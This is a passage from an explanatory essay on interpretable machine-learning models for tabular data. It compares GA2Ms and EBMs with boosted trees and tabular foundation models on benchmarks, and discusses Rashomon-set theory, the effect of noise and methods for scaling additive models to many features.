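Elo counts wins but not their size, so a model that always wins narrowly gets the same rating as one that always wins by a wide margin. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the average percentage gap between a model's error and that of the best model on each table. It measures accuracy by AUC for two classes, log-loss (a penalty for confident wrong probabilities) for more than two, and root-mean-square error for regression, where the target is a quantity. The next table gives separate results for the 38 classification tables and the 13 regression tables. The EBM and LightGBM are tuned and ensembled.

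| Model | Elo, classification | Gap to best, classification | Elo, regression | Gap to best, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |

To convert these percentages roughly into AUC, suppose the best model on a two-class table scores 0.88, which is 0.12 short of perfect. If each gap is a share of the model's own shortfall, the average gaps correspond to an AUC of about 0.846 for the EBM, 0.851 for LightGBM and 0.873 for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM then trails LightGBM by about 0.005, much less than a win rate of 66% might suggest. A difference that small would change few decisions, though the 0.027 between the EBM and Kumo-Tabular might change some.

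The gaps are wider in regression. On a table where LightGBM has an R² of 0.80, the average gaps imply about 0.77 for the EBM and 0.84 for Kumo-Tabular. LightGBM's expected win rate against the EBM rises to 89%. At default settings the two models tie overall, but the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 58% of classification tables and lose on about 75% of regression tables. The regression ratings are uncertain because they rest on only 13 tables (the EBM's lower error bar extends 190 points), but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

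A GA2M can be far less accurate than a black box, as on kin8nm, a dataset from a simulation of a robot arm with eight joints. The task is to predict the distance from the arm's tip to a target. The tip's position depends on many joint angles together, and a GA2M's curves and pair terms cannot fully express that dependence. Dimitriadis and colleagues trained a GA2M on this dataset with every pair of features included, and its R² was 0.61, against 0.82 for LightGBM.

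In a health survey, by contrast, the choice of model made almost no difference. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 442,067 Americans to estimate who had ever had a heart attack. With 37 features, the AUCs of ten models ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The EBM scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, and CatBoost scored 0.8439. Before training, the researchers set 0.005 as the largest acceptable loss of AUC, and the EBM stayed within that margin against every other model.

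Most of these models, including the EBM, had an AUC of about 0.89 when they also used two other features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Such features often result from the heart attack itself, so they are little help in finding people who don't yet have a diagnosis. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, ten times the largest difference between models. But the survey is an easy test for a GA2M, because logistic regression scored 0.8405 and more complex models could improve little on that.

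These results suggest that a GA2M roughly matches boosted trees in classification with a few dozen meaningful features, especially when a linear model is nearly as accurate as the best model. It is more likely to fall behind when the target is a precisely measured quantity that depends on several features at once.

### A GA2M that uses every pair

Dimitriadis and colleagues built a GA2M called CoGA²M, which uses splines instead of trees and gives every pair of features its own term instead of selecting some pairs. For each feature, it combines coarse, medium and fine splines, with 4, 16 and 64 anchor points. The term for a pair multiplies the splines of its two features. Training adjusts all the terms together, as it does the weights of a neural network.

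They ran this model on the 300 tables of a benchmark called TALENT and ranked it by R² in regression and by the share of correct answers in classification. It came 11th of 29 models on the 100 regression tables. It came 7th of 32 on both the 120 classification tables with two classes and the 80 with more. They describe this as the top third, which is true for classification but not quite for regression. The model may have ranked lower than it could have because they ran it with fixed settings while many rivals were extensively tuned, and because they coded categories as evenly spaced numbers, which suits splines badly.

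The ranking does not show that splines or extra pairs make a GA2M more accurate. It looks better than the EBM's in TabArena, where the best version is 58th of 99, but the tables, competing models and measures all differ. In early experiments, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version without pair terms did worse, and that three-feature terms took too much computation and brought no clear improvement.

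Using every pair makes a GA2M much harder to read. A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five features give ten heat maps, and the 23 features in the home-equity model would give 253. To predict what happens when one feature changes in that model, a reader would have to consult one curve and 22 heat maps, which few people could do by eye. A computer can do this exactly and can list the largest terms first, so the model still has an advantage over boosted trees. However, training does not determine how an effect is split between the curves and the heat maps, an ambiguity that purification removes.

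Dimitriadis and colleagues consider their model interpretable and show plots with sensible trends for four tables. They acknowledge that large areas of the heat maps contain no data. In a model of football players, for instance, the heat map for height and contract release fee has steep slopes where there are no players. A reader may mistake these slopes for findings unless the plot marks where the data are.

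### Accuracy on unfamiliar cases

The same slopes matter for prediction under distribution shift, when a model is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether a GA2M is more robust to it than LightGBM, using 48 regression tables with only numerical features. For each table, a search program held out a connected region from the middle of the data for testing, and moved that region to find where a simple model trained on the remaining data predicted worst. The search succeeded in reasonable time on 40 tables. Using the hardest held-out regions, they measured how much each model's R² fell compared with an ordinary random split.

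Results are reported for 22 of the 40 tables. The GA2M had a lower loss than LightGBM on 18 of them, and its average advantage was 0.247 (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). A few large differences raise this average, and the median advantage was about 0.12.

Three rules excluded the other 18 tables. Three tables were too easy, because both models kept an R² above 0.9 after the shift. Six were too hard from the start, because neither model reached 0.5 even on the ordinary split. The third rule removed tables on which neither model had an R² above 0 after the shift. Twelve tables in the supplement meet this condition, including three of the six that were too hard from the start. Leaving out tables where both models fail may be unfair, because one model can fail far worse than the other.

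Two of the excluded tables, cpu-act and cpu-small, concern a computer's processor activity. On the ordinary split, both models had an R² of about 0.98. After the shift, LightGBM fell to about −5.5 on each table, while the GA2M fell to −111 on one and −232 on the other. In the worse case, the GA2M's squared error was 233 times that of always predicting the average. Adding these two tables to the 22 would turn the GA2M's average advantage of 0.247 into a disadvantage of about 13.6.

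A table of laptop prices stayed in the comparison although it meets the same condition for exclusion. After the shift, the GA2M's R² on this table was −0.012 and LightGBM's was −2.356, which gave the GA2M its largest advantage (2.117). The paper reports excluding 13 tables under this rule, but its supplement lists only 12, so the laptop table may have been kept by mistake. Without it, the average advantage falls to 0.158.

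The GA2M had a smaller loss than LightGBM on 24 of the 40 tables and a larger loss on 16. If each model were equally likely to do better on any given table, the GA2M would do at least this well about 13% of the time. This is weak evidence that the GA2M is generally better, and its worst failures were much worse than LightGBM's.

A GA2M should still have some advantage on combinations of values that are missing from the data, if each value and most pairs of values occur in other rows. For example, a table may have no old patients with both diabetes and kidney disease but many old patients with one or the other. A GA2M can learn its curves and pair terms from those patients and add them up. But if the pair terms lack data, a spline can take extreme values there. A tree predicts the same value throughout a leaf, so its errors tend to be less extreme.

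An EBM might share the advantage and avoid the collapse because its terms come from trees, but this experiment did not include one. The experiment changed only which cases the models were given and kept the relation between features and target the same, so it can't show how a GA2M would perform if that relation changed, as it would for asthmatic patients if hospitals stopped sending them to intensive care.

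In a milder and more realistic test, Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models, without retraining, to 430,755 people who answered the same survey in 2023. Every model's AUC stayed within 0.002 of its earlier value, so the EBM was as stable as the others over one year.

### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees were the natural standard for judging a GA2M's accuracy on tables until 2025, when tabular foundation models began to raise that standard. These are neural networks that learn from many other tables, often artificial ones, before they see the user's data. To make an artificial table, a program typically draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each variable from its causes, and picks some variables as features and one as the target. The model sees some rows with their target values and learns to predict the target for the rest. Once it has trained on a huge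 number of such tables, the user can give it the training rows of a real table along with new cases, and it predicts their targets without adjusting its weights.

When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, they found that foundation models excelled on small tables but had important limits. Of the three they tested, TabPFNv2 could handle no more than 10,000 training rows, and TabICL could not predict quantities. Boosted trees were still strong contenders, and other neural networks had caught up with them given enough tuning and ensembling. In TabArena's October 2026 standings, TabPFNv2 at its default settings has a rating of 1,246, about the same as the best EBM. This rating understates its accuracy on small tables, because TabArena fills in substitute results where a model cannot run.

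Newer foundation models are far ahead, taking the first 19 places in the standings that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, while the best version of LightGBM is 25th. Without any tuning, Kumo-Tabular should beat that version on about 96% of tables. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, reports that recent foundation models had a win rate of about 83% on the 189 classification tasks in another benchmark, TabBench V2.

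Cheng and colleagues also report that Kumo-Tabular leads by less on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark of 142 tables that includes larger ones and some where the test cases come from a later period or from different groups than the training cases. Its expected win rate against LightGBM there is about 83% instead of 96%. BeyondArena does not include an EBM, so it doesn't directly measure what a GA2M would lose under these conditions.

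Foundation models can also be slow. In the heart-attack survey, TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second. TabICL's AUC was only 0.001 higher. Both foundation models in that study dated from 2025, and newer ones might have done better. However, the close agreement among ten different models suggests that the survey answers limit accuracy more than the choice of model does.

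These models are at least as hard to read as boosted trees. TabAbax, a fairly small one, has about 29 million weights, and each of its predictions also depends on the training rows that the user supplies. An auditor would need both to reproduce a single decision. But a builder who intends to deploy a GA2M can still run a foundation model on the same table to estimate how much accuracy the GA2M gives up. This is quick because the foundation model needs no tuning. If the two scores are close, as in the heart-attack survey, the builder has little reason to give up a model that people can read. A large gap may mean that the GA2M is missing an interaction or a feature that the builder could add.

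## Why a simple model may match a complex one

Benchmarks show that a GA2M often comes close to boosted trees in classification, but not why, or when a builder can expect the same on a new task. Rudin offers an explanation that does not assume the world is simple:

1. On many datasets, a large number of different models predict almost equally well.
2. If these models are varied enough, simple models can closely imitate some of them.
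3. A simple model that closely imitates an accurate model is also accurate.
4. An accurate interpretable model therefore probably exists, and a search for one is likely to succeed.

As evidence for the first step, Rudin points out that random forests, neural networks and other methods often score about the same on a dataset even though they work in very different ways. Rudin presents the conclusion as only probable and warns that the simple model may be hard to find.

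### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the margin. The margin typically corresponds to a loss of 1–3% in accuracy, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. If the best of a million trees is wrong on 30% of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points, the set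 contains every tree that is wrong on at most 32%. If 500 trees qualify, the ratio is 0.0005.

Whether a simple model counts as close to the best depends on which models are compared. A simple model within 2 points of boosted trees may be more than 2 points behind a new tabular foundation model.

### What the theorems assume

Semenova, Rudin and Parr study a simple class of models inside a complex one. They assume that at least one simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex model on the whole population, not just the training data. They prove that, given enough data, the lowest training error in the simple class will then be close to the true error of the best complex model. But Rudin's argument is meant to show that this assumption is likely to hold, and nobody has the data on the whole population needed to check it.

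To see when the assumption might hold, they imagine that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set. A random sample of 526 models would almost certainly include at least one of these, because the chance of missing them all is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class this way.

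Another of their theorems relies on approximation instead of chance. It assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ, and that models this close together differ in error by at most K × δ, for some constant K. The set then contains many simple models, and a larger set contains more of them. However, the first assumption already places a simple model within δ of the best complex model, because the best complex model is itself in the set. That simple model's error is at most K × δ higher, however small the set is.

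*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the assumptions behind such results as weak. But Semenova and colleagues write that most of their conditions are not easy to verify across the various methods and datasets people use.

Having many accurate models does not guarantee that one of them is simple. In the earlier example, the outcome is the product of three features, each +1 or −1. Many deep decision trees get every case right, since they can split on the features in any order and include unnecessary splits, but no GA2M can do better than guessing. The trees all make the same predictions, so we learn little from their number about whether a different kind of model could match them. This is why Semenova and colleagues also count the distinct patterns of predictions in a Rashomon set.

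Semenova and colleagues tested their ideas on 38 classification datasets, estimating the Rashomon ratio from random samples of decision trees seven levels deep. Where the ratio was large, five methods ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees had accuracies within about 5 percentage points. But accuracies were also similar on some datasets with small ratios, so similar accuracies do not establish that the Rashomon set is large. The researchers describe their correlations as evidence rather than proof.

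Even the "large" ratios were only about one tree in 10^39 or 10^40. A random sample would need more than 10^39 models to have a good chance of including one from such a set, so the random-sampling theorem cannot explain why simple models did well on these datasets. The simple models must be accurate far more often than randomly chosen trees.

### How noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise helps explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Noise here means randomness in the outcome that no model can predict from the features. For example, whether someone commits another crime within two years depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

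A short calculation shows one effect of noise. Suppose each yes-or-no outcome is flipped with probability ρ, independently of everything else. A model with error e then has an expected error of:

e′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If ρ is 0.2, noise raises one model's error from 10% to 26% and another's from 13% to 27.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. With a margin of 2 points, the noise brings the weaker model into the Rashomon set.

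Semenova and colleagues describe a longer series of steps leading from noise to simple models, including choices made by the model's builder. They prove some of the steps and support others with experiments.

| Step | What they prove | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's errors more variable | This holds for several kinds of noise in the outcomes | – |
| More variable errors widen the gap between training and test performance | An upper limit on the gap rises | The gap widened for decision trees on four datasets |
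| The builder notices the gap and chooses a simpler class | – | The best tree depth on held-out data fell as they added noise |
| The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio | This holds for full decision trees, under assumptions about their features and leaves | The ratio fell as models became more complex on 19 datasets |

They infer from the larger ratio that an even simpler model may also do well. In a separate experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets. On average, this increased both the number of sparse trees (trees with few leaves) in the Rashomon set and the number of distinct prediction patterns. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

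In this work, a "simpler" model is one from a smaller or more restricted class, and it may still be unreadable. For example, adding noise lowered the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a model with a hundred trees instead of a thousand is still a black box. Noise reduces the advantage of complexity but does not ensure that a model simple enough to read will be among the best.

### Recidivism and credit

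The best-known example of a simple model matching a complex one concerns COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. CORELS, a program that learns short lists of if-then rules, produced this model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
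- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the final list includes a rule only if it cuts the training error by at least 1 percentage point. To avoid checking every possible list, CORELS drops a partial list once it can prove that no extension would beat the best list found so far, as *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) explains. Rudin reports that the three-rule list is as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data.

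Comparing a rule list with COMPAS shows that courts gain no accuracy from the 130 or more factors in COMPAS. It leaves open whether a rule list can match the best black box, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and the comparison includes no boosted trees or neural network.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared interpretable models, including an EBM, with black boxes trained on the same records from Florida and Kentucky. The models predicted six types of crime over two periods, six months and two years. The black boxes were not significantly better on any of these 12 problems. Models trained in one state tended to do worse in the other, so where the data came from mattered more than the type of model.

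The other standard example uses the home-equity data behind the credit model of Chen and colleagues. The credit-scoring company FICO released these data for a 2018 competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report average results over ten test sets:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
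|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary between classes | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Additive model of Chen and colleagues | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 2 or 3 points. Two even simpler models came close. A decision tree with seven leaves had an accuracy of about 72%, and a GAM with only 11 features had an AUC of 0.791.

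These models differ in which variables they rely on as well as in form, and Rudin's argument depends on this variety. When the researchers shuffled the values of the outside risk score, the loss (a measure of error) rose by 18% for boosted trees but by only 1% for the additive model. Shuffling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change that of the additive model.

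The group that built the additive model also ran the comparison, and more tuning might have improved the black boxes. But logistic regression matched them too, which suggests that these data had little extra structure for a complex model to capture.

### Tasks with little noise

Rudin and colleagues accept that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated rule determines the outcome without noise. The robot-arm data come close to this case, because the arm's geometry largely determines the distance to the target, and LightGBM clearly beat a GA2M on them. Many image-recognition tasks also have little noise, since people rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a dog. But a simple model can still work when noise is low. Almost any method can recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset, because the classes are far apart.

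Rudin and colleagues recommend interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, except when a model is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason, or when there is no practical way to build an interpretable one.

A surrogate model that explains a black box has to reproduce the black box's outputs, which follow exactly from the inputs, so its task has no noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between how simple a surrogate is and how closely it fits, even on data where a simple model could have predicted the real outcomes as well as the black box did.

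### When a restriction costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the models a builder may choose. They split the error of the chosen model into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on the whole population. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

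Suppose the best complex model has an error of 20% and the best simple one 22%. If the builder has only a few hundred cases to choose a model with, the chosen complex model's error might be 5 points above the best, and the chosen simple model's 1 point above. The simple model then has the lower error, 23% against 25%. With millions of cases, both gaps are close to zero, and the complex model has the lower error, 20% against 22%. A restriction to simple models that improves accuracy on a small dataset can therefore reduce it on a large one. This fits the pooled comparison of GAMs and neural networks, in which the networks tended to do better on larger tables.

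The analysis assumes that the builder decides what counts as interpretable without looking at the training data, so it does not cover a builder who rejects or edits a model after seeing its curves.

A restriction can also increase computing time without reducing potential accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or E". With many yes-or-no features, no known algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form in reasonable time, and theorists think that none exists. But every such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, which an efficient algorithm can learn. With 20 features, the algorithm may have to consider up to 64,000 conditions, so the resulting model is hard to read even though it can be learned efficiently.

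### The work of finding a simple model

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. Someone who knows the field has to decide what would make a model readable, choose meaningful features and investigate anything odd in the data. Many organizations lack people with this training. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before turning to software.

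Rudin replies that, in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model matters more than saving analyst and computer time. Spending that time can also improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the models, correcting the data and retraining.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers have little need to develop interpretable methods where other methods independently check the results of opaque ones. They see opaque methods as a way to speed up analysis for the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that collects data faster than astronomers can analyse them. An image published in 2024, for instance, used observations from 2018. Independent checks are harder to arrange in lending,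 because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

New software is reducing the computation the search requires. Programs released since 2022 can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple classes, so users can pick a model that suits their knowledge or standard of fairness. One such program found the 1,365 best sparse trees for the COMPAS data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a full list still takes immense memory and time even for sparse trees, and presents a program that finds almost all of the set with a small fraction of both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, which lists the trees from best to worst and stops once it has enough good ones. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the Rashomon set to several kinds of model at once, but notes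 that efficient methods exist for only a few classes.

The search for an accurate simple model may also fail because of the software. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a decision-tree program from 1984 that many courses still teach, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, the group of models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. A builder who tries only CART could wrongly conclude that no readable tree is accurate enough.

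## What changes as the number of features grows

Most results so far come from tables with a few dozen features. Weld and Bansal expect builders to need a black box when there are thousands or millions. Extra features increase the computing needed to fit a model, the data needed to tell real patterns from chance ones, and the effort needed to read the result. These three grow at very different rates, and a method that reduces one may leave the others unchanged.

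### Counting the pairs

With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 possible pair terms, so multiplying the number of features by ten multiplies the number of possible pair terms by about a hundred. The table shows some consequences under simple assumptions.

| Features | Possible pairs | Pairs that look real by chance | Cases needed to detect one real pair | Time to read every heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
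| 10 | 45 | 2 | 1,100 | 45 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | 61 | 1,700 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 25,000 | 2,800 | 4 working years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5,500 | 4 million working years |

The figures in the third column apply if no pair has a real effect and the builder accepts every pair that passes an ordinary 5% significance test. To avoid these false pairs, the builder can use a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of accepting even one to at most 5%. A pair's test statistic must then exceed about 3.26 with 45 pairs and 5.33 with 499,500 pairs.

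The fourth column gives the number of cases at which a real pair has an even chance of passing that threshold. If the pair explains 1% of the remaining variance, its correlation with the remaining errors is 0.1, and with n cases its test statistic is about 0.1 × √n. This reaches 3.26 at about 1,100 cases and 5.33 at about 2,800. The number of cases needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs.

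Real tables are less favourable than this. The calculation assumes the builder knows the shape of each interaction in advance, whereas FAST tries many cuts for each pair, so a pair with no real interaction is more likely to score well by chance. Tables with many features also often have few rows. A medical dataset discussed below has 369 features, and therefore 67,896 possible pairs, but only 1,822 patients.

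Computing time is rarely the main limit if the program only has to rank the pairs. At a million pairs per second, a program would score all the pairs of a million features in about six days. The reading times in the last column, at one minute per heat map, become impractical from about a thousand features. Weld and Bansal suggest sorting the terms by importance or having an expert group them by meaning, but note that it is unclear how to measure importance.

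### Interpretable methods on wider tables

Billa and colleagues tested nine interpretable regression methods on 137 tables and seven interpretable classification methods on 79 tables with a yes-or-no outcome. For each method, they calculated how its score varied with properties of the tables, including the number of features.

In regression, EBMs and decision trees tended to score lower on tables with more features or fewer cases per feature. The scores of linear models and symbolic regression depended much less on either. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. The version in this study first kept at most 12 features, which probably explains why extra features had little effect on its scores.

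The EBM still had the best average rank in regression, and linear models were near the bottom, so they had less accuracy to lose. The study may also exaggerate the EBM's difficulty with wide tables, because Billa and colleagues allowed each EBM at most two pair terms and 200 rounds of boosting. EBMs often train for thousands of rounds. Two pair terms may be enough for a table with 45 possible pairs, but they are more likely to miss an important pair when there are 1,225.

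In classification, no ranking of the methods was stable, whether the tables had many features or few. Billa and colleagues also tested no black boxes, so their study can't show whether the gap between interpretable models and black boxes widens as features are added. But one of their results suggests that the number of features is a minor factor. When they tried to predict which regression tables would be hard for all the methods, it helped little. Better predictors were how closely the best single feature tracked the target, how far the relation was from a straight line, and whether similar cases had similar outcomes.

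### Cutting a fitted model down

An EBM gives every feature a curve, whether or not the feature helps. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, shorten a fitted EBM with the lasso, a standard statistical method for removing terms from a model. They keep the shape of each term, multiply it by a weight of zero or more, and choose the weights that minimize:

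prediction error + λ × (sum of the weights)

The penalty pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, and the program deletes those terms. A larger λ deletes more of them.

Greenwell and colleagues tried this on records of 1,822 people with ALS, a progressive nerve disease, to predict how fast each person's condition would change. The EBM had 379 terms, made up of a curve for each of the 369 features and ten heat maps. The lasso kept 19 terms, and the error hardly changed. However, they chose λ using the same test data they used to measure the error, so the true loss of accuracy may be somewhat larger.

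Nineteen terms are far quicker to look through than 379, but these 19, nine curves and all ten heat maps, are awkward to read. Every heat map involves the same feature, apparently the time since the disease began, but that feature's own curve is gone, so readers have to combine ten heat maps to see how it affects a prediction. Greenwell and colleagues mention a stricter method that would keep a pair only if one or both of its features also keep their curves, but they did not try it.

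Performance dropped more clearly in their other example, which used insurance records with 85 features. The lasso cut the model from 95 terms to 12, and its AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.728. That drop is about as large as the estimated average gap between the EBM and the best foundation model in TabArena. Yet the shorter model did no worse at the original task of picking the 800 customers most likely to hold a caravan policy. Its list included 134 policyholders, compared with 131 for the full model.

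### Choosing the terms during training

*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid fitting the unwanted terms. The models are additive, and each curve or pair term is a small neural network. The builder sets the number of terms before training, for example 50 curves and 50 pair terms. At first, the input to each network is a weighted mix of all the features. Training gradually shifts almost all the weight to one feature. After 4,000 steps, the program fixes that feature as the input and continues training the curve.

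Selecting terms saves a lot of memory. A model with every pair could not run on more than about 100 features, even on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. For 500 features, such a model would have about 850 million parameters, while one limited to 500 curves and 500 pair terms has 7.5 million.

Choosing the features during training also tends to work better than choosing them beforehand. On small photographs of clothing, where each of the 784 features is a pixel, a model with 50 curves chosen during training was right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 57% when the researchers instead chose beforehand the 50 pixels that individually carried the most information about the type of clothing, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and so the 50 best pixels repeat one another. Choosing beforehand was slightly better on one of the six datasets.

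### Sharing parts between terms

A neural additive model normally trains a separate network for each feature's curve. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, train a single network that produces 100 basic curves, h₁ to h₁₀₀, and give each feature i its own mix of them:

fᵢ(x) = aᵢ₁h₁(x) + aᵢ₂h₂(x) + … + aᵢ₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x)

Each additional feature then needs about 100 parameters instead of a network with about 6,400. For a collection of news articles with 146,016 features, most of them words, this reduced the model from 984 million parameters to 18 million.

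The resulting model is as readable as any other GAM with the same number of features, because each feature still has one curve. Sharing also makes the curves more stable. When Radenovic and colleagues trained both kinds of model 100 times on California house prices, the shared version's curves varied about a fifth as much from run to run. Nobody could look through all 146,016 curves for the news data, but a typical article involves only about 150 words, because 99.9% of the values are zero. A reader can check one prediction by adding the contributions of those words to a constant for all the absent ones.

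Polynomial models extend the idea of sharing to pairs. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) describe one called SPAM in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*. Instead of storing a weight for each pair, it stores one number per feature and squares their weighted sum. With three features and the numbers 1, 2 and 3, this gives:

(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃)² = x₁² + 4x₂² + 9x₃² + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₃ + 12x₂x₃

The three numbers determine all three pair weights (4, 6 and 12), and in the same way 1,000 numbers determine the 499,500 pair weights of 1,000 features. The pair weights in a single square can't vary independently, so the model adds up several squares with different numbers. With ten squares, it needs about 10,000 numbers. Dubey and colleagues report that the model matched neural networks and XGBoost on data with up to hundreds of thousands of features.

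A computer can recover the exact weight of any pair from these numbers, so nothing in the model is hidden. This low-rank structure solves the computing problem and reduces the number of parameters to estimate from the data. But it does not by itself reduce the number of pairs a person must consider to understand the whole model, because in general none of the 499,500 weights is zero.

### Fewer and simpler pair terms

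GRAND-SLAMIN', which Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues introduced in 2023, does address the difficulty of reading a model with many terms. It builds its terms from trees and learns during training which few pairs of features to include. Whoever builds the model can also restrict the selection, such as by allowing a pair only if its features also have their own curves, which would prevent the odd result in the ALS model.

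Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that a short list of heat maps is still hard to read if the maps are irregular. An EBM's heat maps can have jagged contours and sudden local jumps, and an expert may be unable to tell whether such a pattern makes sense. BAM has no separate curves. It adds up a small number of pair terms, each a single smooth hill or valley with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe each term: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and its width in four directions.

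One BAM model estimates a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the *Titanic* from three terms. One term raises the estimate for women in first class, another lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the last raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the three terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to the log-odds. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a total of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. A reader can check each term against what historians know about the evacuation.

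Koike compared a 15-term BAM with other models on six tables. The results on the table of hourly bicycle rentals, which has 13 features, show how much the pair terms can matter.

| Model | Typical error in number of bicycles (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| EBM with curves only | 99.8 |
| BAM, 15 terms | 66.0 |
| GRAND-SLAMIN' | 58.0 |
| EBM with pair terms | 49.4 |
| XGBoost | 40.6 |

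At the default setting Koike used, the EBM with pairs may have up to 65 heat maps as well as its 13 curves, so BAM has about a fifth as many plots. BAM was also much more accurate on this table than an EBM with curves only. But on four of the other five tables, it was slightly less accurate than the curves-only EBM, which is also easy to read. Koike did not tune the models, and a tuned GRAND-SLAMIN' in particular might do better.

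Koike has in mind factories where engineers must find the few important variables among hundreds of sensor signals, but the widest of the six tables has only 21 features before coding. The argument that ellipses are easier to check than irregular heat maps is plausible but untested, because the study did not ask anyone to read the plots. A smooth ellipse can also hide the kind of sudden jump that revealed errors in the hospital records discussed earlier.

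### What more features do to the reader

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested how the number of features affects people using a model. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how it worked or only its predictions.

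People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who could see how a model worked were also less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

Eight weights are far less to read than a typical GA2M, so a model can become harder to read long before it has hundreds of terms. Slack and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, also found that people's answers became less accurate as the number of arithmetic steps increased. These results come mostly from people doing short tasks online. A physician who spends an afternoon inspecting the curves of a sepsis model has more time and knows what to look for, so the price experiment is better evidence about showing a model to people as they make quick decisions than about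 auditing it beforehand.

### Language models as readers

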